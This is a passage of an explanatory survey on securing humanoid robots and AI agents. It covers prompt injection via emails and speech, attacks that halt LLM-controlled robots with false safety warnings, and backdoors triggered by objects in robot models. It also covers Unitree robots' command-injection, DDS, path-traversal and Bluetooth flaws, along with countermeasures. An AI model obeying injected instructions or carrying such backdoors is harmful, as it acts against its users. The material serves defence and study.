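# Information security for intelligent robots and AI agents: what protections they need and how to test them before deployment

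## What has to be protected in a robot or an AI agent

Information security protects data, software, and the functions that depend on them. It has three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the software without permission. Availability means that both are there when someone needs them. Engineers developed these aims for ordinary computers, where the usual losses are files, passwords and working hours. A robot adds cameras and microphones in people's homes, and motors strong enough to hurt someone. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or a robot body. Even without motors, it can do harm by sending a letter, emptying a folder or paying a bill.

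Researchers have shown all three aims failing in robots. In *SoK*, a review of 89 studies bearing on humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) cite a loss of confidentiality in SoftBank's social robot Pepper. Another team found that it sent its camera and audio streams over Wi-Fi without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could watch and listen. They also cite a loss of integrity in an industrial arm. Researchers changed the code that issues its movement commands, and the arm behaved differently while its status display still showed normal operation, so an operator looking at the display would have had no reason to press the stop button.

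Availability is less obvious, because people tend to think of it as a website going down. A legged robot stays upright by running a control loop in which sensors report tilt and joint angles, a controller computes a correction, and the motors apply it. The loop repeats within milliseconds. If the data come late, the controller corrects a posture that the robot no longer has. In *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, Li, Wang and colleagues ran a competing program on robots' own computers to test the effects of such delays. Crude overload did little harm to a small wheeled robot, because its software detected the stale data and halted it. The software did not detect subtler delays, and the robot planned its route on an outdated map and hit a wall. The study's only humanoid, the OP3, ran only in simulation with real computing hardware attached, so if it fell, as Surve and colleagues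 say, the fall was simulated.

### One instruction through a household robot

*Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic robot design as a chain of sensing, planning and acting. Perception turns raw sensor data into the positions of obstacles, planning turns a map into waypoints, and control turns waypoints into motor commands. Newer robots put a language model near the front of this chain to interpret requests such as "Bring me the glass on the counter."

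A microphone picks up the sentence, and a speech-to-text program on the robot or a remote server transcribes it. The model then receives the transcript, a camera image and the conversation so far. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulates a home robot whose model responds by choosing one of 25 actions, such as going somewhere, picking something up or stopping. An attacker can interfere through the microphone or the camera. Anyone within earshot can add words to the transcript, and unless the robot also identifies speakers, the transcript doesn't show whether the owner or a visitor spoke. The camera is open to adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a learned model err, such as a printed pattern that hides a person from a detector.

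The robot must then turn the chosen action into movement. Some robots pass a named action to a separate planner. Others use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Helix*, the humanoid maker Figure AI's account of its own model, describes combining a general but slow vision-language model with a control policy that is fast but not general. At this stage, the weak point may be the model file itself. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, in the model driving a robot arm. The arm worked normally until a particular everyday object came into view.

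The plan then travels through the middleware, the software that a robot's programs use to exchange messages. A common choice is ROS 2, an open-source robotics framework, running over the DDS messaging standard. The planner publishes a target speed or joint position, and the motor controllers receive it. If the middleware does not check who sent a message, a malicious program on the same network can impersonate the planner. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists such impersonation among the threats to four-legged robots. The motor controllers also have their own firmware (the software stored on a device that starts and runs its hardware) and stored settings, and a changed setting can make every later movement slightly wrong.

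The last part to protect is the maker's cloud service. Surve and colleagues separate it from the onboard loop because the robot can keep its balance without it, while learning, software updates and telemetry (data about its state or surroundings that a device sends to its maker or operator) go through the cloud at their own pace. The cloud service is still not the least urgent part to protect, because whoever controls the update server can replace nearly every program the instruction has passed through. Data also flow out of the robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid maintained connections that sent audio, visual and movement data to outside servers without its user's explicit consent.

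### One instruction through an email agent

Now take an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment account. Its user types, "Find the plumber's invoice and pay it."

The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools into a text for the model. The model replies with a request to search the mailbox. The program runs the search with a credential the user granted earlier and adds the emails it finds to the model's input. The model then picks out an amount and an account number and requests a payment, which the program makes in the user's name. The payment service receives a valid login and a plausible sum.

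The email is the most exposed weak point. A stranger may have written it, but the model receives it in the same text as the user's words and has to work out from wording and position which of them carry authority. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text, speech or images in an agent's surroundings that the model treats as an instruction from its user. The sender needs no password and no flaw in the mail program. Other weak points are more conventional. Anyone who holds a stolen credential can use it. The company behind a tool can alter what the tool returns, and the model's provider may see every email that passes through. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, a hostile sentence added to them today can influence a payment next month.

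The kitchen robot and the email agent both take in material from strangers, process it with a learned model, and can act on someone's behalf. Steinberg and Gal connect the two when they describe their attack, which stops a robot with spoken warnings, as doing to availability what prompt injection does to integrity.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm from faults and accidents, while security concerns harm from an adversary. A safety engineer can estimate how often a sensor breaks and install a spare, assuming both will rarely break at once. But an adversary chooses when to attack, and if the sensors share a weakness, the spare adds no protection. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Not an Accident* that guarantees against collision can likewise hold against accidents but fail against someone who sets out to defeat them.

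A security failure becomes a safety failure when it affects how a machine moves. In 2015, hackers remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee as someone drove it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Neupane and colleagues trace the weakness to a lack of code signing, the use of digital signatures to verify that software comes from the device's maker. Without it, an intruder could reprogram a chip in the car to send instructions to the steering and brakes. Robots that use the DDS middleware, including some surgical robots, face a similar risk. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports several flaws in DDS, with possible consequences ranging from interrupted service to loss of control or safety.

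The two goals can also conflict. Safety requires that anyone who sees a child near a moving arm can stop the robot by shouting "stop", but security requires that a stranger cannot command it. Steinberg and Gal tested whether an attacker could exploit this conflict by inserting short, ordinary safety warnings into the transcripts of a simulated robot. In the worst multi-turn setting, the model halted in 98.3% of trials, while single phrases, averaged over all models and defences, halted it in about 2% to 34%. They then tried seven versions of the model's standing instructions, and every version that made the attacks less effective also made the model less responsive to genuine hazards. The tests used text and generated pictures rather than a real microphone in a noisy room, so the percentages will not carry over to a robot in a kitchen. The conflict probably will, because the transcripts of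 a false alarm and a true one can be identical, and no wording of the instructions can then distinguish them.

### Who might attack

Calling a robot "secure" means little without a threat model, which is a description of what is being protected, who might attack it, and what access and abilities the attacker has. Three kinds of attacker recur in the literature.

Someone nearby can talk to the robot, hold things in front of its camera, touch its ports or join its wireless network. This person may be an ordinary user, as Bao and colleagues assume, for instance a visitor in a hospital where a robot carries medicine and accepts requests from anyone present.

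A remote attacker, working through the internet, a phone app or the cloud service, gives up physical proximity but can reach many robots at once. A hidden loudspeaker disturbs one robot, whereas a compromised speech-to-text service could disturb a whole fleet. Steinberg and Gal consider such a service the most scalable route for their attack. Surve and colleagues cite an internet scan that found more than 100 systems running ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, that strangers could have controlled without logging in.

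A robot's supplier has access to it before the buyer does. Mayoral-Vilches describes the G1 as a mixture of Chinese hardware, open-source middleware and the maker's own control software, each of which adds another party the owner has to trust. The supplier may be dishonest, under pressure from a government, or careless with the keys to its update server, in which case a remote attacker can gain the same access. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) compare a hijacked robot to an insider threat, since it is already inside the building and people are used to it. They consider attackers ranging from lone criminals to hostile states. Their worst scenarios, which include coordinated attacks on ports and fuel stores, are warnings about a possible future because they assume artificial general intelligence and large numbers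 of capable robots.

### Three differences from an ordinary computer

Humanoid robots have to work among people. Surve and colleagues call them "perimeter-less" because an attacker can walk up to one in a hospital ward or a shop without first breaking into anything. This sets them apart from servers, which a company can keep in a locked room, but less so from cash machines and parked cars, which the public can also approach.

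Robots also leave less time for security checks than office networks do. In an office network, Surve and colleagues note, an alarm that comes a few seconds late may be tolerable. Walking and grasping often run on cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds. The balance layer in Figure AI's newer humanoid system runs at 1,000 cycles a second, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, so all the work in a cycle, including security checks, has to fit in one millisecond. A check that takes longer can only help investigators afterwards. This limit applies to checks on sensor readings and movement commands, but not to much of the other security work. For example, a robot can verify the signature on an update while it charges.

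The third difference is that learned behaviour has no complete specification to test against. Figure AI says in *Introducing Helix 02* that a neural network has replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code for whole-body control. In hand-written code, an engineer can find the line that limits a joint's speed and compare it with the written requirement. The network has no such line, so testers can only try it in many situations and count the failures. The Decoder pointed out that Figure AI had published no error rates. It is also hard to trace a learned behaviour to its cause. Steinberg and Gal suspected that one model halted so readily because of its safety training. When they undid that training, the attack's success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

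Hand-written robot software can also lack a complete specification. Li and colleagues examined 241 timing bugs in widely used programs for robots and self-driving cars, and in well over half of them the developers had left out the timing requirement or stated only part of it. A developer can add a missing timing requirement once someone notices the gap, but nobody knows how to write a complete description of what a person looks like to a camera.

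### A new problem or a neglected old one

It is unclear how much of this calls for new protection and how much calls for existing measures that makers have not applied. Surve and colleagues argue that humanoids have a "distinct security profile" that existing models do not fully capture, and they propose a seven-layer model. Mayoral-Vilches calls the challenge "critical and distinct" for five reasons: physical harm, the number of sensors, permanent connections, autonomous decisions and complex supply chains.

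The flaws people find in these robots are often much more familiar. Mayoral-Vilches found static encryption keys in the G1, an old mistake in connected devices, and Bao and colleagues cite weak authentication over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and DDS in commercial humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues think existing best practices for machines of this kind, "if properly applied", could mitigate the risks in most contexts.

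Neither side has much evidence. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid, and many of the attacks in their catalogue come from experiments on cars, drones and factory arms, with a sentence added on how a humanoid might suffer the same attack. The evidence for the familiar flaws comes from the few robot models that researchers have taken apart, and researchers first find what they already know how to look for, such as a static key. An AI model that obeys the wrong person is harder to spot because the flaw may leave no trace in the code.

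## Securing the robot's computer, keys and communications

A robot's main computer resembles a phone's. When Mayoral-Vilches opened the chest of a G1, the humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree, he found an eight-core Rockchip processor, eight gigabytes of memory and a combined Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. The operating system was Linux. Such a computer needs the same kinds of protection as a phone. It should start only its maker's software, install only genuine updates, hold keys that no other unit shares, accept commands only from devices its owner has paired with it, and keep its programs from interfering with one another.

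Most of the public evidence on whether humanoid makers apply these measures concerns Unitree. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches explains that researchers focus on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. A more expensive robot may have the same faults, which nobody outside its maker has looked for. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports similar flaws in other machines, which let strangers control other people's Shark robot vacuums and take over a military-style robot dog.

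### Starting only genuine software

A computer starts in stages. A small program loads a larger one, which loads the operating system, which starts everything else. An attacker who replaces an early stage therefore controls all the later ones. During start-up, secure boot runs each piece of software only if its digital signature is valid.

To make the signature, the maker first computes a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The maker then signs the hash with a private key that stays at the factory. The matching public key can only check signatures, not create them. During production, the maker permanently burns a fingerprint of the public key into fuses inside the processor. At power-up, permanent code in the processor loads the first start-up program from storage and checks its signature. That program checks the core of the operating system, and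 the core checks the files it loads. If a signature fails at any stage, the robot stops there or starts a small recovery system.

Secure boot prevents an attacker's changes to signed software from surviving a restart. Andreas Makris, who discovered a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots with Kevin Finisterre, told IEEE Spectrum that an intruder could add a program to the start-up routine to send out data and block new firmware. If the signed files included the start-up routine, the robot would reject the altered version. The same check would reject signed software altered by someone who opened the case and rewrote the storage chip.

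Secure boot does not fix flaws in the genuine software, so an intruder who loses access when the robot restarts can use the same flaw to get back in. It also does not cover files that must change in normal use, such as maps, settings and the owner's own programs.

Secure boot would not have detected an attack through a flaw in Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot, because the attack left Unitree's own software intact. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-27510 (a CVE is a public identification number for a known security vulnerability). Owners can build programs for the robot in a phone app. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2026-27510 Detail*, the robot ran these programs with root access, meaning full control over its operating system, without checking whether anyone had altered them. An attacker could alter a program with access to the owner's phone, or offer a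 malicious one in the app's community marketplace and wait for someone to import it. The code ran when the owner pressed a button on the controller, and it stayed assigned to that button after a restart.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found this flaw and a related one during seven days of work on a robot they had bought. A signature on each program would have exposed tampering on the phone. It would have helped less in the marketplace, because a signature identifies a program's publisher but doesn't make the program harmless. Running owners' programs under an account that can only request movements would give better protection there.

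The flaw also shows the limits of severity scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and its base score combines how easy an attack is with how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The security company VulnCheck gave the Go2 flaw 6.4, or medium, under version 4.0. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179 · Unitree · Unitree Go2 Firmware+1* (2026) lists 9.6, or critical, under version 3.1. VulnCheck's rating treats the app as the vulnerable system and the robot as a downstream system, and version 4.0 gives less weight to harm to downstream systems. Neither base score measures the risk of the robot running into someone.

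Nobody has publicly shown how well the G1's start-up checks work. Mayoral-Vilches lists several weaknesses in the start-up chain of the robot's Rockchip processor, but he takes them from published vulnerabilities and other people's reverse engineering. One of the most serious, in a widely used start-up program, applies only if the G1 runs an affected version.

### A separate key for each robot

When all robots of the same model share a key, that key is only as safe as the least protected robot. Anyone can buy one robot, take it apart at leisure and extract the key, which then works on all the others.

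At the factory, a protected part of the robot's processor, or a separate security chip, generates a private key that never leaves it. The maker signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to the robot's serial number. When the robot later connects to the maker's server, the server sends it a random number, the robot signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. An attacker who records this exchange can't reuse it to impersonate the robot, because the server sends a different number each time.

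Mayoral-Vilches found a shared key in the G1. Unitree uses two layers of encryption to protect the files that determine which programs the robot starts. The outer layer uses a 128-bit key, which is too long to guess, but the key is the same on every G1 and is stored in the robot's software. He recovered it in under 0.02 seconds. The inner layer depends on identifiers of the individual robot, such as its network address, and withstood more than 500 attempts to reverse it.

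This does not clearly show that individual keys work better. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter paper on the same robot, note that the inner layer starts from a 32-bit number. A computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities, although the researchers did not complete such a search. The files were protected mostly because nobody outside Unitree knew the exact formula.

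Individual keys also have to be protected from the robot's other programs. The G1 kept a private key for its connection to Unitree's cloud in a file that any program on the robot could read. A security chip prevents programs from copying the key, though an intruder with root access can usually still use the chip to sign data while that access lasts.

### Pairing, and two attacks over Bluetooth

Pairing establishes which phones and controllers may give a robot orders. In a sound design, the robot and the phone exchange freshly generated public numbers, from which both can compute the same secret but an eavesdropper cannot. A stranger's phone could do the same, so the owner also has to confirm the connection in a way the stranger can't, such as by pressing a button on the robot or typing a code from under its cover. The robot then stores the phone's key and rejects commands from any device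 whose key it has not stored.

Pairing keeps passers-by from connecting to the robot. It does not help if malware has infected the owner's phone, or if the robot stands in a hospital corridor where anyone can press the pairing button. It also fails if there is a flaw in the code that handles messages before pairing is complete.

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre made public a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots under the name UniPwn. The robots use Bluetooth to receive the name and password of their owner's Wi-Fi network. According to IEEE Spectrum, the robot accepted anyone who could use an encryption key built into its software, and Makris had already published that key in July. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the G1, H1 and R1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds all shared the key.

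The robot then inserted the Wi-Fi details into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could send a command in place of a network name and the robot would run it with root access. This flaw is called command injection, and web developers have had to guard against it since the 1990s. Either of two ordinary measures would have helped. Individual keys and proper pairing would have kept strangers from sending any Wi-Fi details, and treating the details strictly as data would have made them harmless even if a stranger sent them.

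An attacker had to be within Bluetooth range of the robot. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the injection flaw a severity score of 7.3. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* lists three related flaws with scores of 8.2, 5.0 and 4.7. The discoverers warned that an infected robot could search for others nearby and infect them.

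Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September, nine days after the publication, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would distribute them soon. The passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes does not include a firmware version.

The robot that Laflamme attacked in 2026, the research and education version of the G1 humanoid (G1 EDU), handled its Bluetooth key differently. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), which draws on Laflamme's own account, reports that the robot sent its key to any nearby device, but encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it. The cloud did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. As a result, giving the robot an individual key provided little protection.

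With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled. A second error, a long-known type of flaw called a buffer overflow, then gave him root access. The Bluetooth program reserved a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but did not check whether the data fitted, so an overlong message overwrote neighbouring memory. To exploit this reliably, he also needed information that he obtained through a separate flaw in the robot's chatbot.

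INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) scores this Bluetooth attack at 7.7 under CVSS version 4.0 and 7.5 under version 3. The scores would be higher if the attack were easier, but VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates its complexity as high. Laflamme also made one compromised G1 attack another. He tried this with only two robots in the same room, so it is unknown how far such an infection would spread through a warehouse.

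Unitree responded better this time. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud in July 2026 and paid Laflamme $5,000, including $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack. According to *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained before the repair. The check only applies to new requests, so Unitree would still have to replace any keys that have already leaked.

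### Updates that an attacker cannot forge or reverse

Signed updates extend secure boot to software that arrives over the network. The maker signs each release together with its version number and the robot model it is for. The robot downloads the release into a spare area of storage, so its current software keeps working. It checks the signature, then restarts into the new version. If it fails to start properly, the robot returns to the old version.

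An attacker who takes over the update server can control the robot if the robot installs whatever the server sends. If the robot installs only updates with a valid signature, and the signing key is kept on a computer without an internet connection, the attacker can withhold updates but cannot forge them. Signatures do not protect the robot if the signing key is stolen or the maker signs something harmful.

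Signature checks alone do not stop an attacker from installing an old release with a known flaw, because that release still carries a genuine signature. To prevent this, the robot stores the lowest version number it will accept in a hardware counter that can only go up, and it rejects anything below that number. The maker raises the counter once a new release has proved reliable. Raising it too early creates a safety problem. If the new release then makes the robot stumble, the owner cannot return to the version that let it walk properly until the maker signs that version again under a higher number.

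Mayoral-Vilches reports that an AI agent running on the G1 listed "unverified update packages" as one of several weaknesses. If the agent is right, this would be among the most serious of them, but the study doesn't demonstrate that a false update can be installed.

None of this helps owners who cannot find out which firmware version contains the fix. The Hacker News could not verify a fixed firmware release for either of the G1 EDU attacks (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Хакер reports that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether public firmware included them. For CVE-2026-27509, a network flaw in the Go2, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22178 · Eclipse+1 · Eclipse Cyclonedds+1* recommends any firmware later than 1.1.11, while vuln.today's *Go2 Edu Firmware* states that no patch exists. Neither statement comes from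 Unitree. Whatever legal duties a maker has to report vulnerabilities, its customers need a list that matches each flaw to the version that fixes it.

### Keeping the chatbot away from the legs

A humanoid runs many programs at once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted 26 background programs on the G1, for jobs ranging from balance to conversation. Isolating these programs from one another limits what an intruder gains by breaking into one of them.

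On Linux, the maker can give each program its own account, and the operating system stops it from changing the others' files. For stronger protection, the maker can confine a program to a container, where it can access only the files and devices it needs. A separate computer for the motors, with a limited connection to the computer that communicates with people and the internet, is stronger still. All of these are forms of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

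The other G1 EDU attack, CVE-2026-76639, used the chatbot to take control of the whole robot. Users could upload documents for the chatbot to draw on. The chatbot did not properly check file names, so an attacker could use the name to place a file in a folder of their choice, a weakness called path traversal. One of these folders belonged to a service that ran scripts with root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that the attack relied on. A program that relayed messages from the network to the robot's internal messaging system did not require a login, and every program on the robot could read an encryption key. The attacker had to be on the robot's network. The flaw scores 8.7 under CVSS version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3, higher than the Bluetooth attack, mainly because this attack is simpler to carry out.

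According to Хакер, the robot's computer controls its camera, speaker and motors, so anyone with root access to that computer can control the robot. Paganini quotes Laflamme as warning that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

If the chatbot had run under its own account, with no permission to write to the script folder, the attack would only have misplaced a document. Mayoral-Vilches had already identified this weakness in September 2025, eleven months before Laflamme published, naming insufficient isolation between critical and non-critical programs as one of the G1's main vulnerabilities.

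Isolation has two limits. First, accounts and containers all depend on the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can remove the separation between them. Second, programs on a robot have to communicate, so an intruder can misuse a permitted request without defeating the isolation. For example, if the chatbot may ask the robot to wave, an intruder in the chatbot can make the robot wave while it is carrying a tray.

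### How a robot's programs find each other

In ROS 2, each program is made up of one or more nodes, which exchange messages on named topics. For example, a camera node publishes images on one topic, and any node that uses images subscribes to that topic without having to specify which program produces them.

The DDS middleware connects publishers and subscribers without a central server. When a program starts, it announces itself to the local network, and it repeats the announcement at regular intervals. Other programs with the same domain number reply with their own details. The domain number keeps separate groups of robots from mixing, but it is not a password. The programs then exchange lists of the topics they publish and subscribe to. If a publisher and a subscriber match, messages flow directly between them, over the network or through shared memory.

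The older ROS had a central directory, called the master, where every program registered without a login. If a laboratory's firewall left the master open to the internet, anyone could look up the robot's programs and send them messages. The internet scan that Surve and colleagues cite found exposed systems this way. Such exposure is less likely with ROS 2, because its discovery announcements do not normally leave the local network. But ROS 2 also requires no login by default, so any device on the same Wi-Fi can exchange messages with the robot's programs.

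The other Go2 flaw that Laflamme and Peng reported, CVE-2026-27509, is a direct result. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* reports that one of the robot's topics accepted program code from anyone on the network. The robot saved the code, assigned it to a controller button and ran it with root access when someone pressed the button. VulnCheck scores the flaw at 8.5. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that DDS messages were unencrypted, which would let a listener on the same part of the network collect sound, video and laser scans.

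### What DDS Security adds, and what it costs

DDS Security extends the DDS standard with identity, access rules and encryption. ROS 2 supports it, but developers have to switch it on.

Each program receives a private key and a certificate signed by an authority that the robot's maker or owner controls. When two programs discover each other, each proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate, and they agree on secret keys for their messages. Each program also has a signed list of permissions. The speech program's list might allow it to publish transcripts but not joint positions, and the motor controller would ignore a joint position from it even though its certificate is valid. A signed set of rules determines whether messages on each topic are sent unprotected, with a code that reveals tampering, or encrypted.

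If the Go2 had used these features, a stranger's laptop could not have joined, because it would have lacked a valid certificate. But ROS 2 also has a permissive mode in which a program that lacks security files starts without protection, and a developer who turns it on to solve a problem in the laboratory may forget to turn it off.

The delay from encryption depends mostly on message size. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the G1's camera can deliver 30 colour images a second at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed image is 6.2 megabytes. If a processor core encrypts one gigabyte a second, which is plausible for a chip with built-in encryption instructions, each image takes about 6 milliseconds to encrypt and about as long again to decrypt. A 300-byte joint command takes 0.3 microseconds at the same speed, plus a small fixed delay for each message. That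 is short enough even for a balance loop with a one-millisecond cycle.

Encryption also reduces the benefit of shared memory, which lets one program write an image once and the others read it in place. An encrypted image has to be decrypted into a second copy before any program can use it. Start-up takes longer too, because every pair of programs has to complete the identity check. If each of the G1's 26 background programs joined DDS separately, there would be 325 pairs.

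These estimates suggest that a maker can protect movement commands with almost no overhead but may have to choose which images to encrypt. Averages can hide the subtle delays that caused problems in Li and colleagues' tests, so a maker has to measure the longest delays on the robot with all its programs running.

DDS Security leaves several weaknesses open. Programs must be able to read the first announcements before they share a key, so an outsider can still detect a robot and flood it with false announcements. An attacker may also be able to reach a flaw in the DDS software before any identity check. An intruder who takes over a legitimate program gains its certificate and permissions. The G1 EDU's unprotected bridge is a variant of this problem. A bridge needs valid credentials to pass commands from a phone into the robot, so if it accepts commands from anyone, anyone can send the robot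 commands with the bridge's permissions.

A robot's software can also become outdated. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 used Foxy, a release of ROS 2 that its developers had stopped supporting in May 2023, more than two years before his study.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

The study by Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, is also the main source on the G1's telemetry. He took the robot apart, analysed the files and programs in its storage, watched it run, and attacked its encryption. He read the telemetry by intercepting messages inside the robot just before it encrypted them. He withholds how he first gained access to prevent misuse.

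The robot connected to two servers in China within five seconds of starting. Every five minutes it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing its battery cell voltages, tilt, joint positions and temperatures, program states and memory use. The researcher found no privacy notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. If someone stopped the programs that sent the reports, another program restarted them.

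The amount of data sent is much less certain, because the study's figures conflict. It reports rates of 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. At that rate, the first server would receive about 11 gigabytes a day, enough for many hours of video. But the study also reports that only 187,378 bytes went to the first server and 27,301 to the second during the ten-minute recording. At that pace, the first server would receive about 27 megabytes a day, roughly 400 times less.

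The likely explanation is that the study calls its figures "delivery rates", the name Linux gives to its estimate of how fast the network carried a connection's latest burst of data. A robot that sends a short message and then nothing can have a high delivery rate and still send very little data. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues repeat the rates in their shorter paper without the byte counts, so readers could mistake them for a continuous stream. For that session, 27 megabytes a day is the better estimate.

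The most alarming claim about the G1 is that it sends sound and pictures to China. The researchers state this in the summary of their full study, but concede in the shorter paper that "our limited telemetry inspection didn't allow us to confirm this". They found that the robot captured sound continuously without indicating it and contained software for streaming video to a cloud service, but they only inferred that it sent sound and pictures to China. The traffic they counted to the first server, about 2.5 kilobits a second, could not have carried live video and was barely enough for heavily compressed speech. They did not count traffic on the chatbot's separate connection to a third server. That connection may well carry what people say to the robot, since a chatbot that relies on a remote service has to send the conversation there. The robot did not verify the server's identity on that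 connection, so an attacker intercepting it could have posed as Unitree.

A similar caution applies to the study's second scenario, in which a hacked robot attacks other systems. Mayoral-Vilches ran an AI agent on the G1 to search for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud. The agent found the readable private key, and the cloud rejected an attempt to connect without credentials. The researchers prepared a login with the robot's own certificate but did not attempt it, for ethical reasons, so whether it would have worked is unknown. Alias Robotics develops the agent software, and the study concludes that organisations need such software to defend themselves.

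Despite its warnings, the study grades the G1's security B+ and calls it probably the most elaborate on any commercial robot so far. Its comparison with the rest of the industry lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, which contradicts its earlier description of a key built into every G1.

Unitree has not addressed the telemetry findings in detail. Piacente (2026) reports in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that the company replied once to the researchers and then stopped responding. Its September 2025 LinkedIn statement refers to "network-related issues", and the part IEEE Spectrum quotes does not mention telemetry.

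Mayoral-Vilches recommends that owners put the robot on a separate Wi-Fi network and block its connections to the two servers. This stops the robot from sending data to them, but its update program uses the same servers, so the owner may also miss the firmware that repairs the flaws described above.

### Known attacks and missing countermeasures

There is no good evidence that criminals or governments have used any of these flaws. GCVE's *Unitree Multiple Robotic Products Command Injection* (2025) lists only proof-of-concept code for UniPwn, and GCVE's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* (2026) does the same for the Go2's network flaw. Despite its title, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert*, a security vendor's post about the G1 EDU, describes demonstrations by a researcher, reports no sign of criminal use, and notes that the two flaws are not in the American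 government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The absence of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because owners have little chance of noticing an attack on a robot that keeps no trustworthy record of its activity.

The table lists the countermeasure that would have stopped or limited each flaw. Where two severity scores appear, the first uses version 4.0 of the scoring system and the second uses version 3. The score for UniPwn uses version 3.

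| Flaw | Weakness and access needed | Severity | State of the fix | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, CVE-2025-35027 (Go2, B2, G1, H1) | Command injection behind a shared key; Bluetooth range | 7.3 | Unitree announced fixes in September 2025 without naming a version | Individual keys and pairing; strict handling of Wi-Fi details as data |
| Go2 network flaw, CVE-2026-27509 | No authentication on a DDS topic; same network, and a button press by the user | 8.5 / 8.0 | Databases disagree; no confirmation from Unitree | DDS Security with access rules |
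| Go2 app flaw, CVE-2026-27510 | No integrity check on owners' programs; access to the phone or a shared program, and a button press | 6.4 / 9.6 | Unconfirmed | Restricted account for owners' programs; signatures against tampering |
| G1 EDU network attack, CVE-2026-76639 | Path traversal in the chatbot; same network | 8.7 / 8.8 | Patches reportedly ready for most problems; no confirmed release | Isolation of the chatbot; login on the bridge; file name checks |
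| G1 EDU Bluetooth attack, CVE-2026-76640 | Missing authentication and a buffer overflow; Bluetooth range | 7.7 / 7.5 | Cloud fixed in July 2026; no confirmed firmware release | Pairing before any exchange; ownership check in the cloud; memory-safe code |
| Shared key for the G1's configuration files | Same key in every robot; a copy of the files | None | Unconfirmed | Individual keys in a security chip; signatures on the files |
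| G1 telemetry without consent | Maker's design; no attacker needed | None | No detailed reply from Unitree | Opt-in consent; a firewall that still admits signed updates |

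## Protecting sensors and learned models from manipulated inputs

Signed software and encrypted messages ensure that a robot runs its maker's programs and that those programs receive what the sensors recorded. But the sensors can still record something false, and a learned model can misinterpret what they record. An attacker can therefore change the robot's movements in three ways without breaking into its computer.

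An attacker can feed a false signal directly into a sensor. Surve and colleagues cite experiments in which sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency destabilised drones. The gyroscope registered a rotation that had not happened, and the flight controller corrected for it. A walking robot that measures its balance with similar sensors could fall in the same way.

Another is to place an adversarial input in the scene. The camera records the object correctly, and the model misreads it. In 2020, according to Neupane and colleagues, researchers subtly altered a speed limit sign and caused Tesla cars to speed up by 50 miles per hour. (Prompt injection through written signs is a separate problem.)

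The third route is a backdoor, which enters through the training data or a model that the maker downloads. The sensors work and the scene is genuine, but a trigger makes the robot perform a movement the attacker chose. A second sensor can expose a false signal in the first, but it does not help if both sensors feed a model with a backdoor.

### Making an obstacle disappear from a laser scan

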